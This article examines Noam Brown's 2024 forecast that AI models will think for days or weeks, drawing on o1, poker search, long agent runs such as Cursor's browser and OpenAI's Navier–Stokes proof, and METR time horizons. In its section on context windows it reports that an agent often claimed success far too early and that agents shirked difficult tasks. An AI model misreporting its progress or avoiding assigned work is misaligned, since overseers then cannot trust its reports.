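# Noam Brown's 2024 forecast that AI models will "think for hours, days, even weeks"

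## What did Noam Brown predict in September 2024, and why?

Noam Brown is a researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, who previously built programs that beat professional poker players. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model that writes out a long private line of thought before it answers. Brown, who had helped develop it, explained it in a thread on X. He wrote that o1 "thinks for seconds, but we aim for future versions to think for hours ..." He warned that "inference costs", the costs of running a trained model, would be higher, but asked "what cost would you pay for a new cancer drug?" He asked the same about "breakthrough batteries" and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and ended by saying that AI "can be more than chatbots." Thompson (2024), an analyst of AI models, reproduced the post in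 full.

Brown gave his reasoning in the rest of the thread. "The longer it thinks, the better it does on reasoning tasks," he wrote of o1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new 'o1' model thinks longer to give smarter answers*. Progress therefore no longer depended only on larger training runs. He also acknowledged that o1 was not always better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, that many tasks did not need reasoning, and that the preview version sometimes made mistakes at tic-tac-toe.

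### What o1 was

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. It produces them one after another, and each takes some computation. Earlier chatbots started answering immediately, however hard the question was. Romero (2024) remarked in *OpenAI o1* that ChatGPT would use about as much energy on two plus two as on the Riemann hypothesis.

Users had already noticed that answers improved when they told a model to think step by step. OpenAI trained o1 to do this without being told, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. o1 learned to break a problem into simpler steps, detect its mistakes and try another approach when one failed. A model that works this way is called a reasoning model, and its "thinking" consists of tokens that it writes before the answer. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer,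 as opposed to the computation used to train it.

OpenAI hid the raw thoughts from users, showed them a summary, and charged for the hidden tokens. Willison (2024) reported in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that OpenAI's documentation suggested setting aside about 25,000 tokens for them and warned that a request could take from a few seconds to several minutes. So "seconds" was a slightly low baseline. Willison also noted that developers could not yet give o1 any tools. It was therefore not an agent, which is a model that works in a loop, using tools such as a code runner and acting on the results. The difference matters for a forecast about hours and weeks because an agent's total running time includes the time it spends waiting for its tools.

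### The launch plot

OpenAI's main evidence was a pair of plots in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). They show o1's accuracy on the AIME, a contest for strong American high-school mathematicians, against training compute in the left plot and test-time compute in the right. In both, accuracy rises in roughly a straight line, but the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor.

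For example, suppose a model solves 30% of a set of problems when it writes 1,000 tokens on each, and gains 20 percentage points with every tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose too that it writes 100 tokens a second and that its output costs $60 per million tokens, OpenAI's launch price for o1-preview's output.

| Tokens per problem | Time per problem | Cost per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
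| 1,000 | 10 seconds | $0.06 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 100 seconds | $0.60 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | $6 | 70% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.8 hours | $60 | 90% |

Raising accuracy from 30% to 50% costs an extra 54 cents per problem, while the same 20-point gain from 70% to 90% costs an extra $54. After that the line has to flatten, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. A week of thought at this speed would use about 60 million tokens and cost $3,600. That is a small price for a cancer drug, but it would only be worth paying on problems far harder than the ones in the table. OpenAI's plot covers a single high-school contest, so it doesn't show how o1 would do on those harder problems.

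Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) bases its critique on the same arithmetic. Needing exponentially more computation for steady gains is usually a sign of brute force. In a separate experiment, researchers had run ordinary models up to thousands of times per problem and kept the best result, and their plots looked much like OpenAI's. Forethought guessed that o1 did better than brute force but thought the published data hardly showed it. OpenAI had also left the numbers off the computation axis, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also notes, so an outsider cannot tell how many tenfold increases in computation the line covers, let alone extend it to weeks of thinking.

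According to the launch page, GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Compared with a single attempt, the last two methods took 64 and 1,000 times the computation and gained 9 and 19 points. Attempts can run in parallel, so this extra computation didn't require any attempt to last longer.

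### The evidence from poker

Brown held the view well before o1 existed. In early 2023, while at Meta's AI laboratory, he told Imbue that researchers were scaling up the training of language models while the cost of running them stayed fixed. In *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI*, a lecture he gave four months before o1's launch, Brown (2024) discussed the same theme in poker, Go and the board game Diplomacy.

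He told the story most fully in a TED AI talk in October 2024 (transcript on VoiceTube). In 2015, he and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had a poker program play 80,000 hands against four top professionals. The program had practiced on almost a trillion hands, using thousands of processors for about three months, and it made every decision in about 10 milliseconds. The professionals had played perhaps 10 million hands in their lives, but they stopped to think about hard decisions, sometimes for minutes. The program lost badly, by 9.1 big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets) per 100 hands, according to Brown's lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026).

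Brown then found that letting the program think for 20 seconds in a hand improved its play as much as "scaling up the model by 100,000x" and training it 100,000 times longer, according to VentureBeat's report on the talk. At first he thought the result was a bug. In three years of doctoral work, he had scaled his models up by a factor of 100.

The gain came from a more specific method than "thinking" suggests. In poker, the best play in one situation depends on how a player would have acted in others, because opponents infer hidden cards from a player's actions, so a program cannot solve its current situation in isolation. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) had their program work out a rough strategy for the whole game beforehand, then compute a finer one for the part of the game it had reached, repeating this second step as the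 hand went on. Their program Libratus used this technique when it beat four professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017.

The figure of 100,000 seems to come from a smaller game than the one Libratus won. Brown's slides credit the plot on planning in poker to that 2017 paper and describe the setting as "a medium-sized poker game". The figure also compares a well-designed search with no search at all, and the first bit of thinking may well be worth far more than the next.

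There was similar evidence from other games. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, computed for some time before each move and was weaker than top humans when it had to move at once. In a 2021 study of the board game Hex, Andy Jones found that a program could be trained with a tenth of the computation and play equally well if it used 15 times as much at test time. Brown, who rounded the 15 to ten in his talk, concluded that it was far cheaper to multiply the computation used to answer a question than the computation used in training, because training a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars and asking it a question cost less than a penny.

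Irpan (2024), in *late o1 thoughts*, noted that Hex is an ideal case, with perfect information and a clear winner, and suspected that the exchange rate was several orders of magnitude worse for messier problems. He still thought the price gap was so large that any serious researcher had to look into it. In an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown said that extra time helps with a Sudoku, where a solver can try many possibilities and easily recognize the right one, but doesn't help someone who has forgotten the capital of Bhutan. His three examples differ in how easily a solution can be checked. A computer can check a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis line by line, but a cancer drug needs trials in patients, however long a model thinks about it.

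### How people took it in 2024

The enthusiasts mostly praised the direction rather than the model, as Brown had hoped. Romero saw a new paradigm and asked, among other questions, what such models could do with hours, days or weeks. Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, wrote that o1 had brought into production an idea that had so far appeared only in research papers.

Doubters could cite many failures. Romero himself collected cases in which o1-preview miscounted the letters in "strawberry" or failed a riddle that someone had altered to make it trivial, and he worried that days of hidden reasoning would be impossible to inspect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported only modest scores on puzzles that people find easy. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison (2024) quoted three days after the launch, compared working with o1 to advising a "mediocre, but not completely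 incompetent, graduate student" and found that it did not come up with the key ideas on its own. Brown said the reply he heard most often was that people might not want to wait minutes or pay dollars for an answer.

A less noticed objection was more relevant to the forecast. A month before o1, researchers at Google DeepMind and Berkeley had found that extra test-time compute could let a small model outperform one 14 times its size, but only on problems the small model could already solve sometimes. On problems beyond its abilities, additional training was likely to help more than extra test-time compute. Thompson quoted both findings. If they had also held for o1's successors, thinking longer would have helped least on problems like the Riemann hypothesis.

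### What would count as being right

The post is loose as a forecast because "we aim for" expresses an intention, and Brown gave no date, probability or test of success. In an interview in The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, he recalled making a more exact forecast in 2017, when he said with more than 90% confidence that no AI would write a thought-provoking novel within ten years. He conceded that this forecast was not looking good. When he returned to the 2024 aim a year later, in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he described thinking time rising from three minutes to three hours, three days and three weeks. He again gave no dates, and he named expense as an obstacle.

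The post can still be checked once "think for weeks" is defined. The most literal measure is the time from the start of a run to its end. Brown's 2026 slides rank systems this way, from o1's seconds upward. Duration alone proves little, since a program can run for weeks by being slow or repeating itself. A fair standard would require a system to work on one problem for hours, then days, then weeks, without a person steering it, and with results still improving late in the run. A strict judge might insist on a single OpenAI model, since Brown wrote of "future versions" of o1, while a lenient one would accept any company's agent.

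The forecast could instead be about the amount of computation used, which fits Brown's warning about costs well. In the invented example, a week of thought takes 60 million tokens, about 60,000 times as many as the ten-second answer. A thousand copies of the model working on the problem in parallel could write the same 60 million tokens in ten minutes. On this reading, the forecast comes true when systems make good use of roughly that multiple of o1's computation on one problem, however long they take. The poker evidence already mixed time and computation. Brown's thesis slides give Libratus 1,200 processor cores during play, and 20 seconds on all of them is nearly seven hours of work for one core. The weakness of this reading is its baseline, because OpenAI never published how much computation o1 used.

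Another test is how difficult the solved problems are, judged for instance by how long a skilled person would need for them, which is roughly what the evaluator METR's "time horizons" measure. By this test, the forecast comes true if systems complete work that takes people hours, days or weeks, however fast the machine is. The most demanding test would require AI to produce the drug, the batteries and the proof that Brown mentioned. That seems unfair, since he asked what people would pay for such things and did not say that long thinking would deliver them. In the Sequoia interview, Brown acknowledged that returns diminish with longer thinking, and his colleague Hunter Lightman said that some core problems of mathematics might take a thousand years of thinking.

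Hard problems don't always take a model long to solve. In March 2025 Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon, gave o1 his undergraduate exam. The model got a perfect score, taking less than a minute per problem and costing about 25 cents in total. The fastest student with a perfect score had taken half an hour.

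## How long have AI systems actually worked on one problem?

The longest clearly unattended run on public record lasted about a week, in January 2026, sixteen months after o1's release. Brown described the earlier increases in thinking time in July 2025, after an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad: "o1 thought for seconds. Deep Research for minutes. This one thinks for hours" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Deep Research is an OpenAI agent that reads web pages and writes a report.

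The table gives elapsed times. Nearly all come from the developers, who choose which runs to publicize.

| Date | System | Elapsed time | Agents | Human help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2024 | o1 | Seconds, sometimes minutes | 1 | None after the question | Answers to contest problems |
| Early 2025 | Deep Research | Minutes | Not stated | None after the question | Research reports |
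| July 2025 | OpenAI's Olympiad model | Hours | Not stated | None; no tools | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| Sept 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 30 hours | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Over 24 hours | Not stated | Not stated | Few details |
| Jan 2026 | Cursor's browser project | About a week | Hundreds, about 2,000 at the peak | None after the start | A browser with many flaws |
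| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.2 research system | About 12 hours | Not stated | Not stated | Proof of a physics formula |
| Aug 2026 | Claude, protein design | 48 hours | Not stated | A long prompt at the start | Working proteins |
| Sept 2026 | Claude, DNA search | 21 hours | About 950 | "High-level direction" | Enzyme system of unknown function |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes system | 88 hours, plus 17 for checking | About 10,000 | Researchers redirected agents and passed on ideas | Proof |

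OpenAI tested the Olympiad model under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of 4.5 hours and no tools or internet. In Sequoia Capital's interview with its developers, *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the host said models had gone from reasoning for a tenth of a minute to about a hundred minutes within a year. Those figures may describe people instead, because Brown gave similar ones for human mathematicians in a later interview, reported in Chinese by 许 (2026) in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*. He estimated that a person needs about five seconds for a grade-school problem and 100 minutes for an Olympiad problem. Brown described the model's thinking time as "hours", which is better evidence than the host's figures.

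AI systems had already spent days on a single problem when Brown made his forecast. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 took up to three days on some Olympiad problems, as Willison noted. But DeepMind had built them specifically for mathematics, whereas Brown was writing about successors to a general-purpose model. People also had to translate the problems into formal language first.

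The two coding claims from late 2025 are hard to assess. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reported that the model had stayed focused for more than 30 hours on complex tasks, compared with seven hours for the earlier Claude Opus 4, according to Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* (2025). Anthropic's post did not identify the tasks or give the results. Two months later, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reported internal tests lasting more than 24 hours, but The Decoder noted that OpenAI gave no details of the workloads.

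Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, disclosed much more. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor's agents worked for "close to a week" on a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin adds that the system needed no intervention once it had started. Cursor also used agents to move part of its own product from one software framework to another, which took more than three weeks, but Lin doesn't say that they did this unattended. No clearly documented unattended run of more than a week has turned up since, though companies may have kept longer ones private.

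Brown expects run lengths to keep growing, perhaps to months, according to 许. He pointed out that this would create a problem for safety testing, because if companies release a new model every two months, they can't watch it complete a three-month task before release.

### How much of a run is thinking?

Cursor's agents spent much of the week waiting. Hundreds of them shared one large machine and overloaded its disk because they all kept compiling the browser, which means turning its code into a program that the computer can run. Lin found that compiling and similar chores took more time than thinking and coding did. When a later run split the project into many self-contained parts, the agents waited far less and got several times as much done.

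Tools can also account for much of the computation. In Anthropic's protein-design project, Claude could use up to 12,500 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips within a 48-hour session, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. That equals 260 chips running nonstop. Claude used existing programs to design and fold the proteins, so a good part of the chips' work was probably not Claude's thinking. The Olympiad model had no tools, so its hours are the closest match to what Brown predicted.

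The longest runs did not produce the best results. Cursor's browser "kind of works", according to a description quoted in Fortune (2026). Lin blamed the original instructions for the first version's design, which could not be developed into a full browser. Lin also conceded that agents "occasionally run for far too long". By contrast, a system based on GPT-5.2 took about 12 hours to derive and prove a formula in theoretical physics, according to an OpenAI post quoted in the Lean community's Zulip chat archive (2026).

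The DNA search is harder to place. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that Claude had found an enzyme system associated with repeated stretches of DNA, a pattern that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that nobody yet knew what the new system did. Anthropic said its scientists had given "only high-level direction".

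### How a run outlasts the context window

A context window is the most text a model can take into account at once. A model with a 400,000-token window that writes 100 tokens a second would fill it in 67 minutes, or about 22 times in a day of continuous writing. Text returned by tools also takes up space, so a model that uses them fills its window sooner. Developers have combined several methods to keep a run going past that point.

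AI developers start by training models on long tasks. OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to work across several context windows. Lin's first attempt at the browser used a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5, which he repeatedly told to "keep going". It lost track of its work, got stuck on details and often reported success far too early. Cursor got better results with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which followed instructions more precisely.

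Tools help because they give the model new information. An agent that runs its code and reads the error messages can correct a mistake it might otherwise have built on for hours. Tools also let it store work in files, which remain when the context window is cleared. With Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic released a memory tool and a context-editing feature, both meant to let agents run longer.

A model whose work outgrows its context window must carry its progress into a new one. In OpenAI's method, called compaction, the model shortens the history of its work as the window fills up, keeps what seems most important and continues in a fresh window. It repeats this until the task is finished. Cursor's agents also summarized their work, and they kept a file of notes that they had to rewrite frequently instead of just adding to it. Any detail missing from both the summary and the files is lost. Even with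 these methods, Cursor needed to restart agents periodically because they drifted from the goal.

Finally, developers split the work among many agents. Cursor first gave its agents equal roles and a shared file in which to claim tasks. Only one agent at a time could change the file, so 20 agents slowed to the pace of two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then switched to a hierarchy:

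1. A planner takes responsibility for the whole project and divides it into tasks.
2. If a part is too large, the planner gives it to a subplanner, which divides it further.
3. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code, without contacting other workers.
4. The worker sends back a report of what it did, what it found and what worries it.
5. The planner reads the report and sets new tasks.

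With this design, a week-long project can consist of many much shorter pieces of reasoning, and no single context window has to hold a week's work. A strict reader of Brown's post could object that the system worked for a week but no model thought for that long.

### Why use many agents at once?

Brown now works on multi-agent systems, and he explained why in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Noam Brown*, Patel 2026). Longer thinking still helps, he said, but "you don't want to sit around for three years waiting for a response." Waiting time therefore limits serial thinking, in which each step builds on the one before. Parallel agents avoid that wait. Brown compared using them to a founder hiring a team to go faster. He said they are less efficient than one agent because no single agent has all the context.

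When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it measured the efficiency lost by splitting a task among several agents. On some tasks, four agents finished in half the time one agent took, according to a Chinese transcript of the interview (林, 2026, *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说*). The total work, and therefore the cost, doubled. Sixteen agents followed a similar pattern with slightly lower efficiency. The loss depends on the task. Brown said that web research divides up extremely well and mathematics quite well, but he doubted that 10,000 agents would help much in writing a novel.

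OpenAI's agents also have less structure than Cursor's. Any agent can send a message directly into another's context, and OpenAI mostly lets them organize themselves. Brown said this had led to complex cooperation, much like colleagues working together over a chat program.

### The Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026 OpenAI used this approach on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, even though viscosity smooths the flow. OpenAI's agents proved that it can if a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Their solution is a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up while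 its total energy stays finite.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the run began on 1 September, after OpenAI heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, along with some easier questions. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups of agents tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they don't.

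The agents first solved one of the easier questions. Nearly 100 of them took about 50 hours to show that a singularity can form under the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. During the run, they switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and passed them to other groups. Dan Roberts of OpenAI compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

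The agents finished the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them had started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The agents found the mathematics, but people steered them too much for the run to count as unattended.

#### The numbers

The winning effort ran about 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours, with 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. Each agent averaged about 13 million tokens and 270 messages, or about 41 tokens a second and three messages an hour. The run took 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years if the agents had worked one after another.

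These figures assume that the agents generated all 130 billion tokens, rather than reading some of them, and the term "output tokens" supports this. They also assume that all 10,000 agents were active throughout, which overstates the total time because many joined only after the Euler result. If the Euler work began with the first agents, and the full 10,000 were active only for the remaining 38 hours, the total falls to 380,000 agent-hours, or 43 years, and the rate rises to 95 tokens a second per agent.

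Patel said that one person thinking during normal full-time working hours would need 4,000 years to get through 130 billion tokens. At 2,000 working hours a year, this implies about 4.5 tokens a second. The 4,000 years is a conversion of text into human working time, not an estimate of how long mathematicians would have needed to find the proof.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI has not published what its internal model costs to run. Brown called it a "very expensive process" but added that such costs tend to fall,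 according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

#### The dispute over credit

The rumor that prompted OpenAI's effort was about two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had worked on related problems for about a year, using AI models including OpenAI's. On 15 August, according to Scientific American, they proved that the Euler equations can develop a singularity. Their version included an external force, unlike the OpenAI agents' version.

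Buckmaster published the work about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. He asked whether OpenAI had got its direction from the pair's work, and whether the drafts they had put into Codex had played a part. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pushed to exclude Alpöge as an author because he worked for a competitor. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differed significantly. It acknowledged that their result on the forced Euler problem came first, but could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

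Both teams owed a great deal to the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The two had built singularities by combining infinitely many well-behaved solutions, but the force in their construction was not smooth enough to meet the prize's conditions. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. The 88 hours therefore don't include the years of human work that had already worked out much of the approach.

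#### How much did the 10,000 agents contribute?

According to 林, Brown gave most of the credit to the underlying model, which was very capable and could work for a long time, and less than 10% to the multi-agent system. He said OpenAI did not know how long a single agent would have needed, because it had not tried. Its published tests stopped at about 16 agents, and careful experiments with 10,000 would cost too much.

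If every fourfold increase in agents doubled the speed, as in the GPT-5.6 tests, 10,000 agents would be 100 times as fast as one, so a single agent would have needed roughly 8,800 hours, or about a year. If the agents had divided the work with no loss, a single agent would have needed the full 100 years. Either way, the parallel set-up saved a great deal of time, so Brown's 10% makes most sense as a judgment about what made the proof possible rather than what made it fast.

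## What do METR's time horizons say about the forecast?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how hard a task is by how long a skilled person would need to do it. Running times and token counts don't measure this difficulty. METR's graph of its results is probably the best-known picture of AI progress. The graph is relevant to Brown's forecast if he was predicting how much human work AI can replace. Many people also mistake it for a record of how long AI systems run.

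### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method:

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can score, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Another asks for a program that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes), and one of the longer ones for a 30-fold speed-up of a trading simulation (eight hours).
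2. Skilled professionals do the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no usable timings, its researchers estimate the length.
3. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR records how often it succeeds.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The agent's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

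The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which comes to

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 1.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
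| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This agent's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

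### Why a horizon is not a running time

In the first answer of its FAQ, METR says a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. They can often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

METR doesn't publish exact running times, which depend heavily on the company serving the model and on the agent's set-up. But an agent three times as fast as a person would finish a task at the latest horizon of 27 hours in nine hours. An agent five times as fast would take 5.4 hours, and one ten times as fast would take 2.7 hours. So a 27-hour horizon fits the "hours" in Brown's post but isn't evidence for or against "days". A successful week-long run at five times human speed would require a task that takes a person 840 hours, or about five months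 of full-time work.

Models can become more capable while taking less time per task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it answers without writing out any chain of thought. METR's estimates for o1-preview and o1, which did write out their reasoning, were roughly 20 and 40 minutes. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model's time horizon can grow considerably without longer written reasoning.

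Parallel agents complicate the comparison further. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately in an hour. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR, described the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

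Running more agents therefore does not by itself lengthen a horizon. The 880,000 agent-hours of the Navier–Stokes run are the agent time OpenAI used, and a person might have needed far more or far less time for the task. But METR's definition sets conditions on the task, not on the method. If a thousand agents complete work that one person would have had to do step by step, the task's length is still the time that person would have needed, even if the agents took ten minutes.

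### From minutes to 27 hours

In its first results, in March 2025, METR estimated that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table shows later estimates with METR's 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (updated version) | Nov 2023 | 4 minutes | 2–8 minutes |
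| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

All but the last row come from a revision that METR published in January 2026, which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. Much of that drop came from the change in tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for the 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed.

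By early 2026 METR had few tasks left that the best models could not do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the range for Opus 4.6's time horizon and warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. By March Cotra expected more than 100 hours and doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it. In May METR added a notice to its graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

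METR responded with a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. That is much closer to Cotra's first guess than to the second, although the new tasks may not be comparable with the old ones.

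The numbers are roughly consistent. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours takes five doublings, which at 3.6 months each is 18 months, from March 2025 to September 2026. At the original doubling time of seven months, the best horizon in November 2026 would have been only about six hours, so progress has been much faster than the long-run trend. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between the two doubling times in the January revision, so the November figure is not evidence that progress sped up again during 2026.

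Some news reports gave a figure higher than 27 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cited The Information for the claim that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, or 40 hours. Faisal doesn't say which tasks the claim is based on, so "a work week" may just be a generous rounding. Both figures are well within the uncertainty of METR's estimates.

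If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a working month of 167 hours in about September 2027. Kwa and colleagues had expected them to reach that length between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Horizons would then reach 840 hours, the length of a task that might keep an agent busy for a week, in about May 2028.

### How far to trust the figures

The growth rate is more robust than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis without treating the human times as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting people's failed attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. That factor would put the November result anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler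 also notes that the doubling time could be wrong if stronger professionals timed the harder tasks. Testing for this bias would require METR's unpublished data.

METR's measurements are weakest on long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its January set that were estimated to take eight hours or more, and according to Faisal, most of the human times for the new tasks are also estimates. A few tasks can also change a model's horizon substantially. In an analysis METR published in March 2026, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven when METR left out the tasks whose contents were public. A handful of research-engineering tasks explained nearly all of the drop. Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thought the high scores were probably real.

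Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI progress sped up at about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024, as one would expect if Brown was right about the value of thinking longer. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data without assuming that every tenfold increase in task length is equally hard for AI, and found that between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder than shorter ones. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

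METR's estimates, about five minutes for GPT-4o and 20 minutes for o1-preview, both fall within that easy stretch. Some of the jump in 2024 may therefore come from the scale rather than from reasoning. The scale can't account for all of the jump, since Epoch AI saw the change in other measures too, and horizons have kept climbing quickly well past 30 minutes.

### Does the trend hold outside the tests?

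METR's tasks are tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and the person or agent can tell what would count as success. Kwa and colleagues scored the tasks for "messiness", based on features such as a changing environment or a lack of clear feedback. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves. METR also found that horizons were fairly similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight.

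The November update added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal does report some progress, with Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar" when every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has few tasks of this kind, so it can't yet say how fast models are improving at them.

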